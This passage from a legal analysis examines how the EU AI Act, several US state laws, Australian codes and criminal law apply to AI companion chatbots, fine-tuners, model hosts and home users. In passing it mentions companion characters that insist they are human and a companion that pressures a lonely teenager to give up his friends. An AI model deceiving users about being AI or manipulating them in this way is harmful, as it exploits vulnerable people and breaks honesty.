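6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The volunteer trains on 100 million tokens of role-play, which takes

6 × 8 billion × 100 million ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

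That is one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it, the volunteer would need 5 trillion tokens of training data. If the volunteer can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10²³ operations, the level at which they generally treat a model as general-purpose. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that means about 690 billion tokens. (For the largest models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10²⁵.)

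Hardly any companion fine-tunes will come near these figures, and merging models or removing a model's refusals won't either. Although the threshold may be a reasonable way to identify substantially new models, it is a very poor guide to whether a change has made a model less safe.

A modifier who crossed the threshold would have duties only for the changes. The ordinary duties are to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of them requires a model to refuse anything or respond well to a suicidal user. A free and open-source release is exempt from the duties to document the model and inform those companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

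The exemption depends on the licence, so not every open-weight model qualifies. Mistral Nemo should qualify because it uses the Apache 2.0 licence. Llama probably doesn't, because its licence requires companies with very large numbers of users to ask Meta for permission, and the guidelines exclude licences with such restrictions.

Juno's company has a different duty. Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from context. The open-source exemption for AI systems doesn't remove this duty, so it applies to free companion apps too. The company could argue that anyone who downloads an "AI girlfriend" knows it is AI, but that argument is weaker for an app that advertises only a late-night radio host, or one whose characters insist they are human.

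The Act also bans systems that use manipulative techniques, or exploit a person's age or disability, to distort behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. This ban has applied since February 2025 and could cover a companion that pressures a lonely teenager to give up his friends. Proving such a violation would be much harder than proving that a notice was missing.

### The four cases

The table shows whether each law imposes duties on the person or company in each case. Laws that take effect in 2027 appear as they will apply then.

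| Law | Company with an app | Volunteer fine-tuner | Model host | Adult at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Yes, if the companion meets all three tests | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Connecticut, SB 5 (2027) | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| New York, Article 48 (2027) | Yes | Probably not | Only if it offers chat | No |
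| California, SB 1119 (2027) | Yes | Probably not | Only if it offers chat | No |
| China's measures | Yes, for services offered in China | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Australia's codes and standards | Yes | Through the host's terms | Yes | No |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Probably | Probably not | Unclear | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, mainly disclosure | Almost never | Not for storing files | No |

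The California and New York laws may reach the volunteer because they cover anyone who provides a companion, even for free. SB 1119 drops the word "platform" from SB 243's definition of an operator and covers any person who makes a companion chatbot available. The volunteer's best defence is that a file of weights isn't a chatbot. California's definition and New York's Article 48 both require a natural-language interface, and the file has none until somebody loads it into a program. SillyTavern's developers have the opposite defence, since they supply an interface without a model. A listener can combine the weights and the interface into a companion that neither the volunteer nor SillyTavern's developers provided.

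The volunteer loses that defence by setting up a public web page where visitors can chat with Juno. So does a host that adds a chat window beside the download button. The host might then be providing a covered AI companion in New York, even if it regards the window as a demonstration. Under the narrower definition in Article 47, a chat window that doesn't retain conversations would probably not be covered.

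The Digital Services Act requires European hosts to accept reports of illegal content and act on them. That could help remove a model made to produce child abuse images, but the requirement doesn't cover a lawful fine-tune that flatters lonely people.

The American laws regulate providing a companion to someone else, so they do not cover a person who runs one at home for his own use. Connecticut's law and New York's Article 47 both exclude operators from the definition of a user. If Juno's listener counted as the operator of his own companion, these laws would have no user to protect. The EU exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

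The answer could change if the listener let friends connect to Juno on his home computer. Connecticut's definition of an operator includes individuals, so it could cover him. He would then need a crisis protocol and would have to publish it on a website. An attorney general is unlikely to pursue him for failing to do this, but might if his friends were fourteen.

### Criminal law on sexual material involving minors

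Criminal law can reach all four, including the listener at home. The outcome depends heavily on the country and on whether the material is pictures or text.

The newest offences cover models, but mainly those that generate images. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A volunteer who fine-tuned an image model for that purpose could be guilty without generating any images. The offence does not cover a role-play model that writes only text, even if its training data is highly explicit.

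Older laws on child abuse material sometimes cover text. Australia's federal definition includes written descriptions, and state laws on possession do too. In 2008 a New South Wales court held that a similar definition could apply to cartoon characters, so arguing that a child is fictional isn't a reliable defence. The sexual role-plays about children that UpGuard found on exposed servers could be criminal in Australia. A volunteer who knowingly trained a model on such stories might also be guilty of possessing them.

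The United States protects private possession more strongly. The Supreme Court held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that the government can't punish someone merely for having obscene material at home, though that protection doesn't extend to images of real children. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin applied *Stanley* to AI-generated images and dismissed a possession charge, and the government appealed. Federal obscenity law can still cover text. In 2021 a Texas man received a 40-year sentence for running a website of stories and drawings about child sexual abuse, and an appeals court later upheld most of his convictions.

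An American who generates obscene text on his own computer has a stronger defence than one who uses a companion app, because federal law covers sending and receiving obscene material online. Canadian law makes a similar distinction. It criminalises some written material, but the Supreme Court of Canada made an exception in 2001 for work that a person creates alone and keeps private. No leading case settles whether a story written with a language model counts as the user's own creation.

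The liability of the company and the host depends largely on what they know. Juno's company runs the model that generated the reply, even though the user wrote the prompt. If the company's logs show that Juno regularly produces sexual role-play about children and the company does nothing, it can no longer plausibly claim ignorance as a defence. A volunteer who published an ordinary adult fine-tune and never saw the chats would be much harder to prosecute.

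### Free expression, privacy and borders

New York's Article 48 looks especially vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because it restricts flattery and personal opinions as well as sexual content, and the First Amendment protects much speech that is bad for children. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. But in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, so rules about sexual role-play are easier to defend than rules about the opinions a persona expresses. Parsons expects legal challenges if states pass more restrictive AI laws.

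Supporters can reply that these laws regulate a product that imitates a relationship, rather than the ideas in a book or a game, and that adults keep every feature after an age check. The judge in the Setzer case refused to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds. That ruling gives the reply some support but doesn't settle the question, and the age check still burdens adults.

Children could also lose useful conversations with chatbots. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the social media law California passed on the same day would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". SB 1119 partly addresses that concern by explicitly allowing age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. New York's law has no such clause, and its ban on unprompted questions about feelings could stop a chatbot from asking a frightened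 child what is wrong.

Privacy is a problem even without an age check. To detect a suicidal user, a company has to analyse everyone's intimate conversations, and SB 1119 requires it to keep some of them for years. Parental alerts could expose a teenager to a violent parent. The California law says an operator should not notify a parent if this risks serious harm to the child, but a company that knows the family only through a chat may misjudge the danger. New York requires companies to delete age data immediately in most cases, but users can't easily verify that they have done so.

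Companion chatbot laws are also hard to enforce across borders. New York claims authority over companies anywhere if the user is in the state. It can probably enforce that claim against Character.AI's successor, but not against an anonymous developer abroad with no American assets. Chub's withdrawal from Australia suggests that a foreign service may leave rather than comply, though its users can still look for other ways to access it.

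Some regulators do get results against foreign companies. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American developer of Replika, €5 million in 2025 over its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks. But Luka, unlike a volunteer, had a well-known product and Italian customers to lose.

Legislators could extend companion laws to private use, but police would then have to inspect home computers to check whether a chatbot had given the required notice that it was not human. Few people would accept such searches for lawful adult role-play. The case for searching a home is much stronger when there is evidence of child abuse material, and criminal law already allows searches on that basis.
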